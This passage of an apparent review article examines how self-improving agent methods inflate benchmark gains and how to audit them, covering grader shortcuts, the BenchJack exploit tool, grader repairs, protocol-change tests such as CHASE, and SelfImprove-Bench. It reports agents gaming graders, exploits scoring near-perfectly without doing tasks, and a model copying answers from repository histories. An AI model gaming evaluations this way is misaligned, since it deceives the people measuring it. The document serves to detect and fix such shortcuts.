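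Another useful check is to run an agent without the material it is supposed to need. SearchQA asks trivia questions and supplies search snippets for answering them. Zeng and colleagues removed all the snippets and graded the answers by meaning. GPT-5.4 nano's score dropped from 84.2 to 81.9, while the other two models scored slightly higher. The models could answer most of the questions from memory, so SearchQA is a weak test of whether an update improves the use of retrieved text. The classifier that labelled SNLI sentence pairs without the premise exposed the same kind of problem.

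Multiple-choice benchmarks need a baseline agent that follows a fixed answering habit. LiveMathematicianBench turns theorems from recent papers into questions with five options. In 85 of its 177 questions, one option is that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven. This option is the right answer all 85 times. The test set has 106 questions, 46 of them with this option. An agent that picks it whenever it appears and guesses elsewhere would get 46 + 60/5 = 58 correct answers on average, or 55%. The three models' starting scores were 29.0, 38.9 and 37.0, so this agent would beat all of them without reading any mathematics. A table of how often each repeated option is correct would have revealed this shortcut before anyone ran an evolution method.

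Wang, Li and colleagues automated a more aggressive search. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to map how the evaluation handles an agent's output, scan the evaluation for flaws, and build an exploit that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The exploit must go through the official evaluation and use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run. BenchJack found working exploits for all ten benchmarks in the study, including Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The scores were nearly perfect on nine of them.

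BenchJack also listed 219 separate flaws, most of which affect either a single task or every task in the benchmark. The single-task flaws barely changed the total score. The near-perfect scores came mostly from benchmarks where the agent and the grader share an environment, or where the grader relies on output the agent can change.

A failed attack is only weak evidence that a benchmark is secure. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported on an earlier audit by the group behind BenchJack, in which the exploit for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, reached 73%. In the BenchJack paper, it reached over 90%.

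A successful attack shows only that cheating is possible, so someone has to read a particular agent's traces to find out whether it cheated. Wang, Li and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench but had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the repositories' histories.

### The one-rule test

Once the methods have run, their updates may contain dozens of instructions, most of them harmless. Zeng and colleagues had a language-model agent review each instruction and flag any that could explain the gain. They checked each flagged instruction by hand against the updates and the benchmark's evaluation. For each benchmark, they wrote the most likely explanation as one rule, added it to the starting agent, and changed nothing else. They settled on the wording before running the test and did not revise it afterwards.

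The share of the gain that the rule recovers is

r = (S(start + rule) − S(start)) / (S(evolved) − S(start)).

On SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.4 nano's score rose from 33.5 to 64.6 after evolution, a gain of 31.1 points. Given only the rule to write computed values instead of formulas, it reached 62.5, a gain of 29.0 points, so r = 93%. The median r was 90% across the 27 pairs of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points and a rule to test. Smaller gains are excluded because dividing by them makes r meaningless. Zeng and colleagues wrote no rule for LiveBench-Math, where only one of the three gains was distinguishable from zero.

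A high r means that the rest of the update adds little to the score once the rule is in place, but the rule itself may still be useful. PUPA tests whether an agent can get help from an outside model without passing on a user's private details. The rule for PUPA tells the agent to replace those details with placeholders, which is what a user would want, and recovers at least 90% of the gain for every model. Zeng and colleagues found no shortcut in PUPA, ALFWorld or HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark. The median r on these three benchmarks, calculated from their published scores, is 90%, the same as on the seven benchmarks where they found a shortcut and tested a rule. So the test can identify what produced a gain, but someone still has to judge whether the gain is a real improvement.

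A low r does not rule out a shortcut either. On LiveMathematicianBench, the rule to prefer the stronger-result option recovered between none and about half of the gain, because the models often ignored it. With the rule alone, GPT-5.4 nano chose that option on only 4% of the questions where it was correct, compared with 67% with the full evolved skill. The skill exploited the same flaw but stated the instruction more persuasively. It gave a reason for preferring the stronger result, made that choice the default, listed the wordings to look for and repeated the instruction just before the final answer.

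On HoVer, by contrast, the rule recovered just over 40% of the gain for GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Zeng and colleagues attribute the gains to strategies for finding the right articles. Because r is low on both benchmarks, telling these cases apart requires a repaired grader or a close reading of the traces.

### When following a format is part of the task

Many of the rules only specify how the agent should write its answer, which may not count as a shortcut. The two main studies treat this differently: Zhu and colleagues count writing an answer in a form the grader can parse as adaptation, while Zeng and colleagues count adapting to a grader that credits only one format as taking a shortcut.

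Both positions make sense for different purposes. If a payroll system accepts only bare numbers, a method that learns this from failed imports is useful. But a mathematics benchmark is supposed to measure mathematical ability. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 11.5 before evolution and 51.0 after it, because the parser accepted only a bare integer. With a repaired parser, the starting agent scored 80.3, so it could already solve most of the problems. Reporting the 39.5-point gain as better mathematics would therefore be wrong, even if the new formatting is useful.

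One way to separate the two is to tell the starting agent the format. When Zeng and colleagues restored OfficeQA's official instruction and grader, Luna's starting score rose from 35.5 to 61.0, and the evolved agent scored 60.9. Evolution had mostly made up for a sentence missing from the prompt. *SkillOpt* (2026) reports gains of 38.9 points on SpreadsheetBench and 39.0 on OfficeQA, and attributes them to strict requirements for procedure and answer format. That may be true, but a benchmark that doesn't state its requirements gives a large reward for discovering them. (Zeng and colleagues audited the release of SkillOpt-Lite, a lighter variant, and not SkillOpt's own runs.)

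If the format will be undocumented in deployment, discovering it can legitimately be part of the test. Evaluators should then state this in advance and report two gains, one over the original starting agent and one over a starting agent that knows the format. The second gain shows whether a method learned anything beyond the format.

Some formatting rules are harder to defend because they make the answers worse. On SearchQA, the rule to write only the shortest exact answer raised GPT-5.4 nano's score by 8.9 points under exact matching. The same rule lowered its score by 2.0 points when answers were graded by meaning, because the model sometimes cut the correct part of its answer and kept the wrong one. In SpreadsheetBench, 151 of the 281 test tasks include an instruction to write a formula, so an agent that writes a number instead has fairly clearly ignored the request, even if the grader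 accepts it.

### Repairing the grader and scoring again

Zeng and colleagues repaired the eight benchmarks in which they had found a shortcut. They restored the official evaluation where the release had departed from it. They mostly replaced string comparison with grading by meaning, which counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference exactly or if two language-model judges both accepted it. The judges saw only the question, the reference answer and the answer to be graded. For LiveMathematicianBench, they scored only the questions without the stronger-result option.

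The table shows the gains in points for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Benchmark | What the released evaluation rewarded | Reported gain | Gain from one rule | Gain after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | a bare integer | +39.5 | +57.8 | +2.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | values in place of formulas | +38.4 | +39.9 | +5.9 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | one option that is always correct | +36.8 | +9.7 | −1.2 |
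| OfficeQA | a bare value, never requested | +21.1 | +21.4 | −0.1 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | near-exact wording | +14.1 | +15.5 | −0.7 |
| SearchQA | exact wording | +9.1 | +6.4 | −0.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions spanning several articles) | exact wording | +6.7 | +12.6 | +5.5 |
| LiveBench-Math | particular formats on some problems | +3.9 | – | +0.2 |
| ALFWorld | no shortcut found | +10.9 | +8.0 | – |
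| PUPA | no shortcut found | +10.7 | +11.6 | – |
| HoVer | no shortcut found | +9.4 | +3.8 | – |
| IFBench (instruction following) | no shortcut found | +2.7 | – | – |

Across the three models, the median gain on the repaired benchmarks fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points. This median excludes the four benchmarks without a known shortcut, so it describes what happens to gains on flawed evaluations, not to reported gains in general.

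Re-scoring only the starting agent with a repaired grader is often enough to expose a problem. If the reported gain is larger than the remaining headroom, some of it can't be a gain in ability. On DocVQA, Luna's starting agent scored 93.9 with the repaired grader, which leaves 6.1 points of headroom, but the reported gain was 14.1 points.

All three models kept a gain of 5.5 to 7.6 points on HotpotQA. When Zeng and colleagues ran GEPA again with the repaired grader, they traced the gain to better retrieval, because the share of supporting articles the agent found rose by about 10 points. This separate measurement makes the surviving gain much easier to believe. On SpreadsheetBench, a gain of 5.7 to 6.7 points also survived, but because the agent could still avoid some failures by writing values instead of formulas. The repaired grader recalculates formulas with LibreOffice, which doesn't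 support every function.

IFBench uses code to check whether an answer obeys each instruction. Zeng and colleagues graded the same outputs more strictly, counting only the model's original response, and the gains grew. If the evolved prompts had exploited a lenient grader, stricter grading should have reduced the gains, so the increase is evidence against a shortcut. But the gains are only 2.7 to 3.8 points, about as large as the noise in a single run.

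Grading by meaning can also produce errors. Of 100 SearchQA answers that the repaired grader still marked wrong, 36 were acceptable or had a wrong or ambiguous reference answer. Text in an answer can also manipulate a language-model judge, which is one of the eight classes of flaw in the Berkeley study. Anyone who repairs a grader should check some of its decisions by hand, including answers it marked correct.

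### Running the methods again

Re-scoring old updates is not quite fair to the methods, because the faulty grader helped select those updates, and a rule worth 30 points may have displaced something better. Zeng and colleagues therefore reran evolution on several benchmarks, using the repaired evaluation for learning, selection and testing.

Most of the large gains did not return. On OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite gained at most 1.9 points, apart from one 5.8-point gain on SpreadsheetBench from updates that avoided functions LibreOffice doesn't support. On HotpotQA, GEPA gained 8.6, 8.9 and 3.5 points on the three models, while SkillOpt-Lite's scores changed by −0.8, 2.2 and 0.0. The repaired HotpotQA could therefore show a difference between the two methods that was not due to answer format.

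The new runs also showed that whether a method keeps a shortcut depends on how many points the shortcut is worth. With the original SpreadsheetBench grader, all eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite with GPT-5.4 nano discovered the rule about writing values. With the repaired grader, the same rule was worth about 6 points, or two or three selection tasks. Half of the 12 new updates still stated the rule, but only two made the agent follow it, so an auditor who read only the updates would have overestimated the rule's effect.

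The harness methods produced two larger gains, and both needed another audit. On ALFWorld, Meta-Harness and AHE improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna by 16 to 32 points. The starting harness kept only the last two steps of the agent's history, and one run gained 29 points by changing only this setting. The improvement is real, but it mainly shows that the starting harness was poor.

On SpreadsheetBench, AHE gained 7.6 and 8.8 points with the same two models. Zeng and colleagues found that the gain was 11 to 13 points on tasks whose instructions required a formula and only 3 to 4 on the rest. The repaired grader still compared only values, so an agent could pass a formula task without writing a formula. A fully repaired grader would also have to check that the formula is there and that its result changes when the inputs do.

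LiveMathematicianBench was difficult to repair for a different reason. Before running evolution again, Zeng and colleagues added the stronger-result option to more questions as a wrong answer, so it was correct only half the time. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only about 34% of these questions correctly by other means, so choosing the option still worked better. Both methods raised this model's score on the full balanced test, but the gains came entirely from questions with the option.

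Wang, Li and colleagues also found that one round of repairs is often not enough. After a coding agent patched each of the ten benchmarks, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched for new ones, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, three rounds of patching and attacking cut the share to below 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks.

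SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench could still be exploited after patching. Wang, Li and colleagues blame designs that let the agent interfere with its own evaluation, and they think such benchmarks need to be redesigned. The evolution methods show no sign of having found this weakness in Terminal-Bench. The best gains Zeng and colleagues measured there were 1.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas an exploit like BenchJack's would have brought the score close to 100%. A stronger proposer might still find it, so a sudden large gain on Terminal-Bench would be a reason to check the traces for tampering before attributing the gain to a better harness.

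## Changing the presentation while keeping the tasks

A shortcut that works across a whole benchmark can remain after repairs to the grader, and held-out tasks don't reveal it because they share the same protocol. In OfficeQA, the learning and test questions use the same 697 converted documents, so a harness that finds units by reading the line above a table would improve about equally on both sets of questions.

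The stronger-result option in LiveMathematicianBench had this effect in practice. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) evolved a harness for a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on 35 of the questions and tested it on 124 others. The agent correctly answered all 53 test questions that had this option, but only 22 of the other 71 (31%), where the shortcut didn't apply. Its overall score of 60% therefore overstates how well the harness transferred.

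Presenting the same test tasks differently can expose such a shortcut. If the evolved agent then loses its lead over the starting agent, the lead depended on the presentation.

### Measuring the destroyed gain

Zhu and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement. Let H₀ be the starting harness and H the evolved one. R_rel is the average score on the released benchmark, and R_b is the average score on version b, which has the same tasks but a changed protocol. Then

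G_rel = R_rel(H) − R_rel(H₀) is the gain on the released benchmark,

G_b = R_b(H) − R_b(H₀) is the gain under the changed protocol, and

Δ_b = G_rel − G_b is the gain that the change destroys.

In one OfficeQA experiment, an evolved harness scored 8.16 points higher than the starting harness under the released protocol but 5.10 points lower under a changed one, a swing of about 13.3 points.

A new presentation can make the tasks harder for any agent, so the evolved agent's drop in score would not be enough by itself. If both agents lose ten points, the gain stays the same and Δ_b is zero. A negative Δ_b means the gain grew.

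### How CHASE searches for damaging changes

Zhu and colleagues built an evolution method around this measure, called CHASE (Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution). It uses two language-model agents with opposing goals. The proposer edits the harness to raise the score, and the challenger edits the protocol to destroy the gain. On OfficeQA, a round works like this:

1. The proposer studies scores and traces from 49 learning questions and writes three candidate harnesses. CHASE discards any that lose more than 5 points of gain under a protocol change already in its archive, and keeps the best-scoring harness that remains. The current and starting harnesses also compete.
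2. The challenger studies the new harness on 49 other questions, the discovery set, and writes eight executable protocol changes.
3. Automatic checks reject changes that alter the tasks. CHASE runs two of the remaining changes on the discovery set.
4. CHASE freezes the code of the more damaging change and tests it on 24 fresh questions, with five rollouts each. Fresh questions are necessary because the change that looked worst may have done so by luck.
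5. If the change destroys at least 7.5 points of gain on the fresh questions, it enters the archive and constrains all later harnesses.

After three rounds, CHASE selects the best-scoring harness that satisfies the whole archive, and measures it on 76 questions that neither agent has used.

A protocol change has to pass seven checks:

- The question and the correct answer stay the same.
- The documents have the same contents once any renaming is undone.
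- The agent has the same documents, tools and limits.
- The grader gives the same verdicts on a fixed set of right and wrong outputs.
- Only the parts that the challenger declared have changed.
- The change does not depend on particular questions, answers or source files.
- Running the change again gives the same result, and any reversible change can be undone exactly.

For coding tasks, the reference fix must also still pass its tests, and the agent must see the same lines of source code. The last condition ruled out compacting the JSON (structured text with named fields) that the tools return. The benchmark cuts outputs at a fixed number of bytes, so compacting would change which lines of code fit.

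### A destroyed gain still needs an explanation

The 13.3-point loss on OfficeQA came from the first round. The new harness included an instruction to keep track of units and loosened the search so that a passage had to match only one of the query's terms. The challenger suspected that the agent relied on finding units above tables and notes below them, and proposed putting both above the table.

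But the change that ran moved the text of each search result from a field called `text` to a new field, `table_context.content`, and didn't move any units. When Zhu and colleagues later moved the units and notes as well, the evolved agent's average score did not change further (95% interval −3.88 to 3.67 points). The experiment is therefore evidence that the gain depended on the output format, but it doesn't support the challenger's explanation.

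The next two rounds show a weakness in the 5-point limit. In round two, CHASE rejected a candidate that gained 15.3 points under the released protocol and 9.2 under the changed one, because the 6.1-point loss exceeded the limit. Different outcomes in two of 392 rollouts would have reversed this decision. In round three, CHASE accepted a candidate that gained 4.1 points under the released protocol and nothing under the changed one. The limit applies to the loss, so a gain below 5 points can disappear entirely without breaking the limit. Someone choosing a harness would do better to compare candidates by their smallest gain under any of the protocols.

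CHASE's harness scored 0.88 points higher than the starting harness on OfficeQA's 76 final questions under the released protocol (95% interval −3.51 to 5.26). The interval includes zero, so this result doesn't show that CHASE improved the agent.

### The SWE-Bench Pro V2 comparison

The coding experiment produced larger gains. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The new version lets the agent contact only the model's server and grades each patch in a fresh container, so an agent can't download the fix or tamper with the grading environment. The best system solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Zhu and colleagues therefore used the 51-task Hard split, where systems score from 52.9% to 98.0%. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mini-swe-agent, a simple coding agent, with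 30 tasks for development and 21 for the final test.

Zhu and colleagues compared CHASE with HarnessEvolve (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which has its own safeguards. It rejects edits that leak task data or fill the prompt with examples, checks that an edit doesn't hurt performance on recent batches of tasks, and chooses the final harness on held-out tasks. None of these safeguards changes the protocol, so a benchmark-wide shortcut can pass them all. The comparison used a shortened version of HarnessEvolve, with three passes through the learning tasks instead of 20.

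The protocol change puts the issue text between tags and reverses the order of the top-level fields in each command's output. Each harness had five rollouts per task, or 105 in total, under each protocol. The table gives scores in percent, with the number of successful rollouts in brackets, and gains in percentage points.

| Harness | Released protocol | Changed protocol | Released gain | Gain after change | Destroyed gain |
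|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 56.19 (59) | 57.14 (60) | – | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 64.76 (68) | 60.95 (64) | 8.57 | 3.81 | 4.76 |
| CHASE | 67.62 (71) | 67.62 (71) | 11.43 | 10.48 | 0.95 |

HarnessEvolve's loss of 4.76 points equals five rollouts, or the weight of one task. Its agent solved four fewer rollouts, and the starting agent solved one more. CHASE's score didn't change, so its small loss comes entirely from the starting agent's extra success.

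The 95% interval for CHASE's released gain is 1.90 to 22.86 points, which is reasonable evidence that CHASE improved the agent. But the intervals for the differences between CHASE's and HarnessEvolve's scores include zero, so the experiment doesn't establish which method is better.

The test also favours CHASE, because CHASE developed its final harness against this protocol change and HarnessEvolve was not exposed to it during development. A change new to both methods would be fairer.

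It isn't clear that the change in presentation exposed a shortcut. On the ten discovery tasks, it increased the gain of CHASE's second-round harness by 16 points. On the ten confirmation tasks, it reduced the gain by 16 points, from +8 to −8, which is why it entered the archive. Each task is worth 10 points in these sets, so the reversal may be noise. The harness read files in windows of 200 lines, followed a written workflow and had some lessons in memory, and none of this obviously depends on field order or tags around the issue.

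### Syn-Ledger, where the shortcuts are known

The strongest evidence for CHASE comes from Syn-Ledger, which Zhu and colleagues built with deliberate shortcuts. Each of its 320 arithmetic tasks has 12 ledger documents, two of which contain the necessary amounts. In the released version, seven-eighths of these evidence documents have short filenames, and the same proportion has each of four other convenient features, such as a shallow folder or an early place in the search results. In the neutral version, none of the five features helps identify the evidence.

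The table shows scores on 208 test tasks, with three rollouts each.

| Harness | Released version | Neutral version | Released gain | Neutral gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 81.89 | 15.22 | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.59 | 18.27 | +11.70 | +3.04 |
| CHASE | 87.18 | 38.30 | +5.29 | +23.08 |
| Selected on the neutral version | 83.01 | 32.69 | +1.12 | +17.47 |

HarnessEvolve scores higher than CHASE on the released version, but CHASE leads by 20.0 points (95% interval 14.7 to 25.5) when the shortcuts are removed. Testing only on the released version would have favored the wrong method for anyone who can't rely on convenient filenames and folders.

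The neutral version is also much harder for the starting agent, which loses 67 points. The agent can open files only six times per task and sees half a document each time, so it can't read everything. It presumably benefited from the convenient features even before any evolution.

The destroyed-gain measure is harder to interpret here because the headroom grew from 18 points in the released version to 85 in the neutral one. CHASE's value of −17.8 points means that it gained more points in the neutral version, but it also had more room to improve there. If a perfect score is attainable, CHASE captured 29% of the headroom in the released version and 27% in the neutral one, while HarnessEvolve captured 65% and 4%. This suggests that, relative to the headroom, CHASE kept nearly all of its gain and HarnessEvolve lost most of its gain. Whenever a change moves the starting agent's score by more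 than a few points, a comparison should report that score under both protocols.

Surprisingly, the method in the last row of the table finished below CHASE, even though it could select harnesses directly on the neutral version and CHASE had to find the shortcuts itself. That method also had a fixed filter on harness edits, which CHASE didn't have, so the archive may not be the only reason for CHASE's lead. The intervals come from resampling the tasks and don't cover how much the results would vary if the methods evolved their harnesses again.

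### What the guarantee assumes

Zhu and colleagues prove that an archive can limit how much gain would disappear if every shortcut were removed. The proof assumes that applying some of the archived changes in sequence would remove every shortcut, and that there is a limit on how much more damage the changes do together than separately. In Syn-Ledger, the designers know which changes remove the shortcuts, but nobody has a complete list for a real benchmark, so the first assumption can't be checked there.

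The guarantee is also weak with so few tasks. In the simplest case, where one archived change removes all the shortcuts, the true loss is at most the largest measured loss plus

√(8 ln(4m/α) / n),

where m is the number of protocols in the archive, n is the number of test tasks, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − α/2. With m = 2 and α = 0.05, the extra term is 73 points for the 76 OfficeQA questions and 139 points for the 21 coding tasks. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 16,000 tasks. The theory would also require a threshold above 148 points for confirming a change on 24 questions, whereas the experiment used 7.5 to stay within budget. The reported results therefore have to stand on their measured scores and intervals.

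A second theorem says that if the challenger's change isn't confirmed on fresh tasks, no valid change destroys much more gain than the limit, up to estimation error. This assumes that the challenger found the most damaging of all valid changes on the discovery tasks, but in practice it wrote only eight changes and CHASE ran two.

On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, the challenger first tried adding a tag to each search result that stated an offset of +10 lines. This did not reduce the gain on the fresh questions. In the next round, against a new harness, a tag stating an offset of −10 lines reduced the gain by 9.8 points and entered the archive. When the challenger fails to find a harmful change, this shows only that the few changes it tried did no detectable harm to one harness.

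The FinanceBench tag is also questionable. It gives an offset although the text and its boundaries haven't moved, so an agent that acts on it may be responding sensibly to misleading information. The automatic checks accepted this change anyway.

### Deciding what may change

Software can check that a change affects only the permitted parts of the protocol, but people have to decide which parts those are. That decision is hard for the OfficeQA change, which renamed the field that held the text, because some providers guarantee their field names. The 13.3-point loss indicates a shortcut if a company's search tools use varying field names, but not if its tool will keep the name `text`. The coding experiment avoided this problem by reversing only the order of the fields and keeping their names and nesting.

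An alternative is to leave the protocol alone and disable the shortcut in the evolved harness. Ding and colleagues have an auditing agent look for suspicious mechanisms and make the smallest edit that turns each one off. A person reviews the edits before the harness runs again. The edits don't affect the starting agent, so the difficulty stays the same. But this method catches only shortcuts that the auditing agent recognises and can separate from the rest of the harness. In 21 experiments with a significant gain on the learning tasks, the disabled mechanisms accounted for 54% of the gain on average, which Ding and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

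Their approach also depends on what counts as a shortcut. In ALFWorld, the program that Meta-Harness wrote for the smallest model parses the goal with fixed text patterns, looks up the usual locations of 47 objects and never calls the model. Ding and colleagues classify this as overfitting, although the evolved harnesses score almost perfectly on held-out games. Zeng and colleagues had found no shortcut in ALFWorld's evaluation. Rewording the goals would be a useful test, because it should make the fixed patterns fail without affecting an agent that understands the goal.

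### Changes to apply by hand

A comparison doesn't need a challenger agent to benefit from this kind of test. Its organisers can prepare a few changes in advance, hide them from the methods, and run the starting and evolved agents on the same test tasks with and without each change. These are practical choices:

- Rename the tools. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) uses synonyms such as "find" for "search", with a wrapper that translates each name back so that the tool works as before. It also tries meaningless names such as z1, but these remove a clue that the agent may reasonably need.
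- Change the naming style of fields or the format of dates. The milder presets in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) do this. The severe preset also adds irrelevant text and noise, which can make the tasks harder.
- Reverse the order of fields in tool outputs, but keep their names and nesting.
- Reverse the columns of tables and move each header with its column.
- Rename files and folders, unless their names contain information that the task needs.
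- Reword the goal or put tags around it.
- Shuffle the options in multiple-choice questions. This exposes a preference for option C, but not the shortcut in LiveMathematicianBench, because the stronger-result option keeps its wording wherever it appears.

The changes should be as narrow as possible. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) specifies in advance which fields to change, draws the new names from a fixed vocabulary, and does not change the task text or tool order.

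Robustness benchmarks can supply more ideas, but many of their changes go beyond presentation. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) separates variants that keep the correct tool, arguments and result from those that alter the evidence or the expected outcome, and only the first kind is suitable here. Some variants in *AgentPerturb* (2026) leave out a detail that the agent then has to ask for, which changes the task.

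It also helps to rerun both agents on the released version with nothing changed, because the difference between the two measured gains roughly shows how large a loss can arise by chance.

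## Choosing how far the test should lie from the learning tasks

Renaming a field or reversing a table's columns doesn't change what the agent has to do. An update may keep working after every such change and still help only with the kind of task it came from. A test of how widely an update helps therefore has to include different tasks, and whoever sets up the comparison has to decide how different they should be.

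A gain on tasks very similar to the learning tasks supports only a narrow claim, but a test that is too different can miss a real improvement. The table lists the main options, roughly from most to least similar.

| What changes | Example | What a gain supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (replay) | the same farm-planning task, later in the run | later updates did not undo earlier progress |
| Instances | a farm with other crops and prices | the agent learned this kind of task and not just the examples |
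| Difficulty | a farm with more crops, land and days | the update still works when a solution takes more steps |
| Task, same ability | from a card game to farm planning | the update does not depend on one task's rules |
| Ability | from planning to reasoning | the update helps with several kinds of problem |
| Benchmark or domain | from command-line work to bug fixing | the update does not depend on one benchmark's protocol and grader |
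| Base model | the same tasks with another company's model | the update does not depend on one model's habits |

The last row is really a separate direction, because the model can change while the tasks stay the same.

### SelfImprove-Bench

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, built a benchmark around the first five rows. It has six games, two for each of three abilities:

- Planning: in Farm, the agent writes a complete plan for buying, planting and selling crops. In Combat, it plays cards in a series of fights and spends gold in shops between them.
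- Reasoning: in Hero, the agent infers hidden rules from demonstrations in a text adventure. Sweepmine is a version of Minesweeper.
- Exploration: in MC, the agent collects resources in Minecraft. In Astray, it steers a ball through a maze.

A program generates most of the tasks from a game, a difficulty level d and a random seed. A Farm task has 2d + 2 crops and 4d + 4 plots and days, so raising the level from 2 to 4 increases the crops from 6 to 10 and the plots and days from 12 to 20. When agents approach the maximum score, the organisers can generate harder tasks, which a fixed benchmark doesn't allow. The program rejects duplicates by comparing task descriptions, but these include the seed, so two different descriptions can produce the same game. Anyone who generates tasks this way should compare the games themselves.

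The agent attempts the learning tasks one at a time, and the method may change the harness after each one. Some tasks come back later without triggering an update. The benchmark then measures five levels:

- G0 is replay. It compares the agent's score on a repeated task with the score from its first attempt.
- G1 uses new instances of the same game at the same difficulty.
- G2 uses harder instances of the same game.
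- G3 uses the other game for the same ability.
- G4 uses games for a different ability.

From G1 onwards, the baseline is the starting agent, tested on the same tasks as the final agent. At G0, the baseline is an earlier agent that may already have received several updates, so it is harder to beat.

Xu and colleagues tested three methods. ACE adds written lessons to a playbook that the agent reads, AHE edits the prompt, tools and control code, and HyperAgents can also rewrite the part of the program that produces the updates. The table counts the combinations that improved. At G4, they report results only for HyperAgents.

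| Level | Combinations tested | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0, replay | 18 | 10 |
| G1, new instances | 18 | 16 |
| G2, harder instances | 18 | 14 |
| G3, same ability | 18 | 9 |
| G4, different ability | 8 | 5 |

At G0, the other eight combinations scored lower than they had earlier. The tougher baseline probably explains part of this, but later updates can also reduce performance. AHE's score on MC rose from 0.505 to 0.720 on new instances and fell from 0.903 to 0.728 on replayed ones.

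The gains in Combat are the easiest to explain. AHE and HyperAgents each wrote a solver that compares complete plans for a fight and picks the one that leaves the player with the most health. On new instances, AHE's score rose from 0.674 to 1.427 and HyperAgents' from 0.597 to 1.433. (A score of 1 matches the plan found by the benchmark's own search program, which an agent can beat.) On harder instances, AHE's score rose from 0.301 to 1.196 and HyperAgents' from 0.233 to 1.314. We would expect a real improvement to carry over in this way, because a solver should keep working when the fights get longer. ACE, which can only add text, went from 0.533 to 0.592 on new instances.

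The instances used for learning matter too. When HyperAgents learned from a single repeated Combat instance, it scored only 0.772 on new ones.

### When the ranking changes with distance

Xu and colleagues report that the ranking of methods can reverse on harder tasks. On Farm, HyperAgents scores higher than AHE at the learning difficulty (1.179 vs. 1.080) but lower on hard instances (0.942 vs. 1.069).

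But this reversal is in the final scores, and AHE's lead on the hard instances came from its starting harness rather than from learning. Each method has its own starting harness, and AHE's already scored 1.073 on the hard instances, compared with 0.857 for HyperAgents'. Evolution lowered AHE's score by 0.025 at the learning difficulty and by 0.004 on the hard instances, while it raised HyperAgents' score by 0.131 and 0.085. AHE's finished agent is therefore the better choice for hard Farm tasks, but HyperAgents is the better choice of method because it improved its agent at both levels.

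Other reversals do appear in the gains. On Astray, HyperAgents gained the most on the standard mazes (0.120) but lost 0.022 on the harder ones, where AHE gained 0.156. Astray has only five fixed evaluation tasks, though, so this could be due to chance. AHE's Farm agent got slightly worse on new Farm tasks, the worst result of the three methods, but gained 0.118 on Combat, the best of the three.

Transfer between two games also depends on the direction. All three methods improved on Sweepmine after learning on Hero, but got slightly worse on Hero after learning on Sweepmine. The HyperAgents agent that learned on Combat scored higher on Farm than the one that learned on Farm (1.191 against 1.179), while the one that learned on Farm gained nothing on Combat. A test in only one direction could have suggested either that learning transfers between planning games or that it doesn't, depending on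 the direction chosen.

The designers' labels for abilities are also a weak guide to how far a test lies from the learning tasks. The Farm agent that gained nothing on the other planning game did better on both reasoning games than the agents that had learned on those games directly. The agent that had learned on Hero was easy to beat there, because learning on Hero had lowered HyperAgents' score on that game from 0.100 to 0.085. Xu and colleagues do not report repeated evolution runs, so the small differences between methods may not recur.

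### An index that depends on the other methods

To compare gains across games, Xu and colleagues use the Headroom-Closed Index (HCI), which they take from earlier work:

HCI = (s_a − s_b) / (s_r − s_b).

Here s_b is the average score before learning, s_a is the average score after it, and s_r is a reference score. The index is the gain, s_a − s_b, divided by the headroom, s_r − s_b.

Two results at G1 show how much the denominator matters:

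- AHE on Farm went from 1.105 to 1.080, a fall of 0.025. The headroom was 0.074, so HCI = −33.8%.
- ACE on Combat went from 0.533 to 0.592, a rise of 0.059. The headroom was 0.900, so HCI = +6.6%.

The rise is more than twice as large as the fall, but its index is only about a fifth of the size.

Xu and colleagues don't explain how they set s_r. One can recover it from their results by rearranging the formula:

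s_r = s_b + (s_a − s_b) / HCI.

For AHE on Farm, this gives 1.105 + 0.074 = 1.179, which equals HyperAgents' final score. The reference for Combat is also HyperAgents' final score, 1.433, so HyperAgents gets 100% on both games by definition. The reference is about 1.0 in the other four games. On hard Farm tasks it is about 1.30, higher than any of the three methods scored.

A reference of 1.0 would not have worked for Farm because AHE started above 1.0. Its headroom would have been negative, and its drop in score would have counted as a 24% gain. But using a competitor's score as the reference makes each method's index depend on which other methods are included. If the reference is the best final score, removing HyperAgents would lower it to ACE's 1.145, and AHE's index would drop from −33.8% to −62.5% even though its own scores would be unchanged.

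The index also fails near the ceiling. On the hard MC tasks, AHE fell from 1.000 to 0.600, the largest fall in the comparison. This result has no HCI because the headroom was zero, so an average of the available HCI values would omit it.

Even when every value exists, one small denominator can decide the ranking. At G0, AHE and HyperAgents have about the same average gain over the six games (0.101 and 0.098), but their average HCIs are 3% and 20%. Most of this difference comes from MC, where AHE's score fell by 0.175. That fall counts as −179.4% because AHE had started so close to 1. Without MC, AHE's average HCI would be 39%.

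Such an index is still useful when headroom differs a lot between tests, as it did between the two versions of Syn-Ledger. The organisers should then set the reference before the comparison, take it from a source other than the competing methods, and publish the raw scores next to the index.

### Retention ratios and changes of base model

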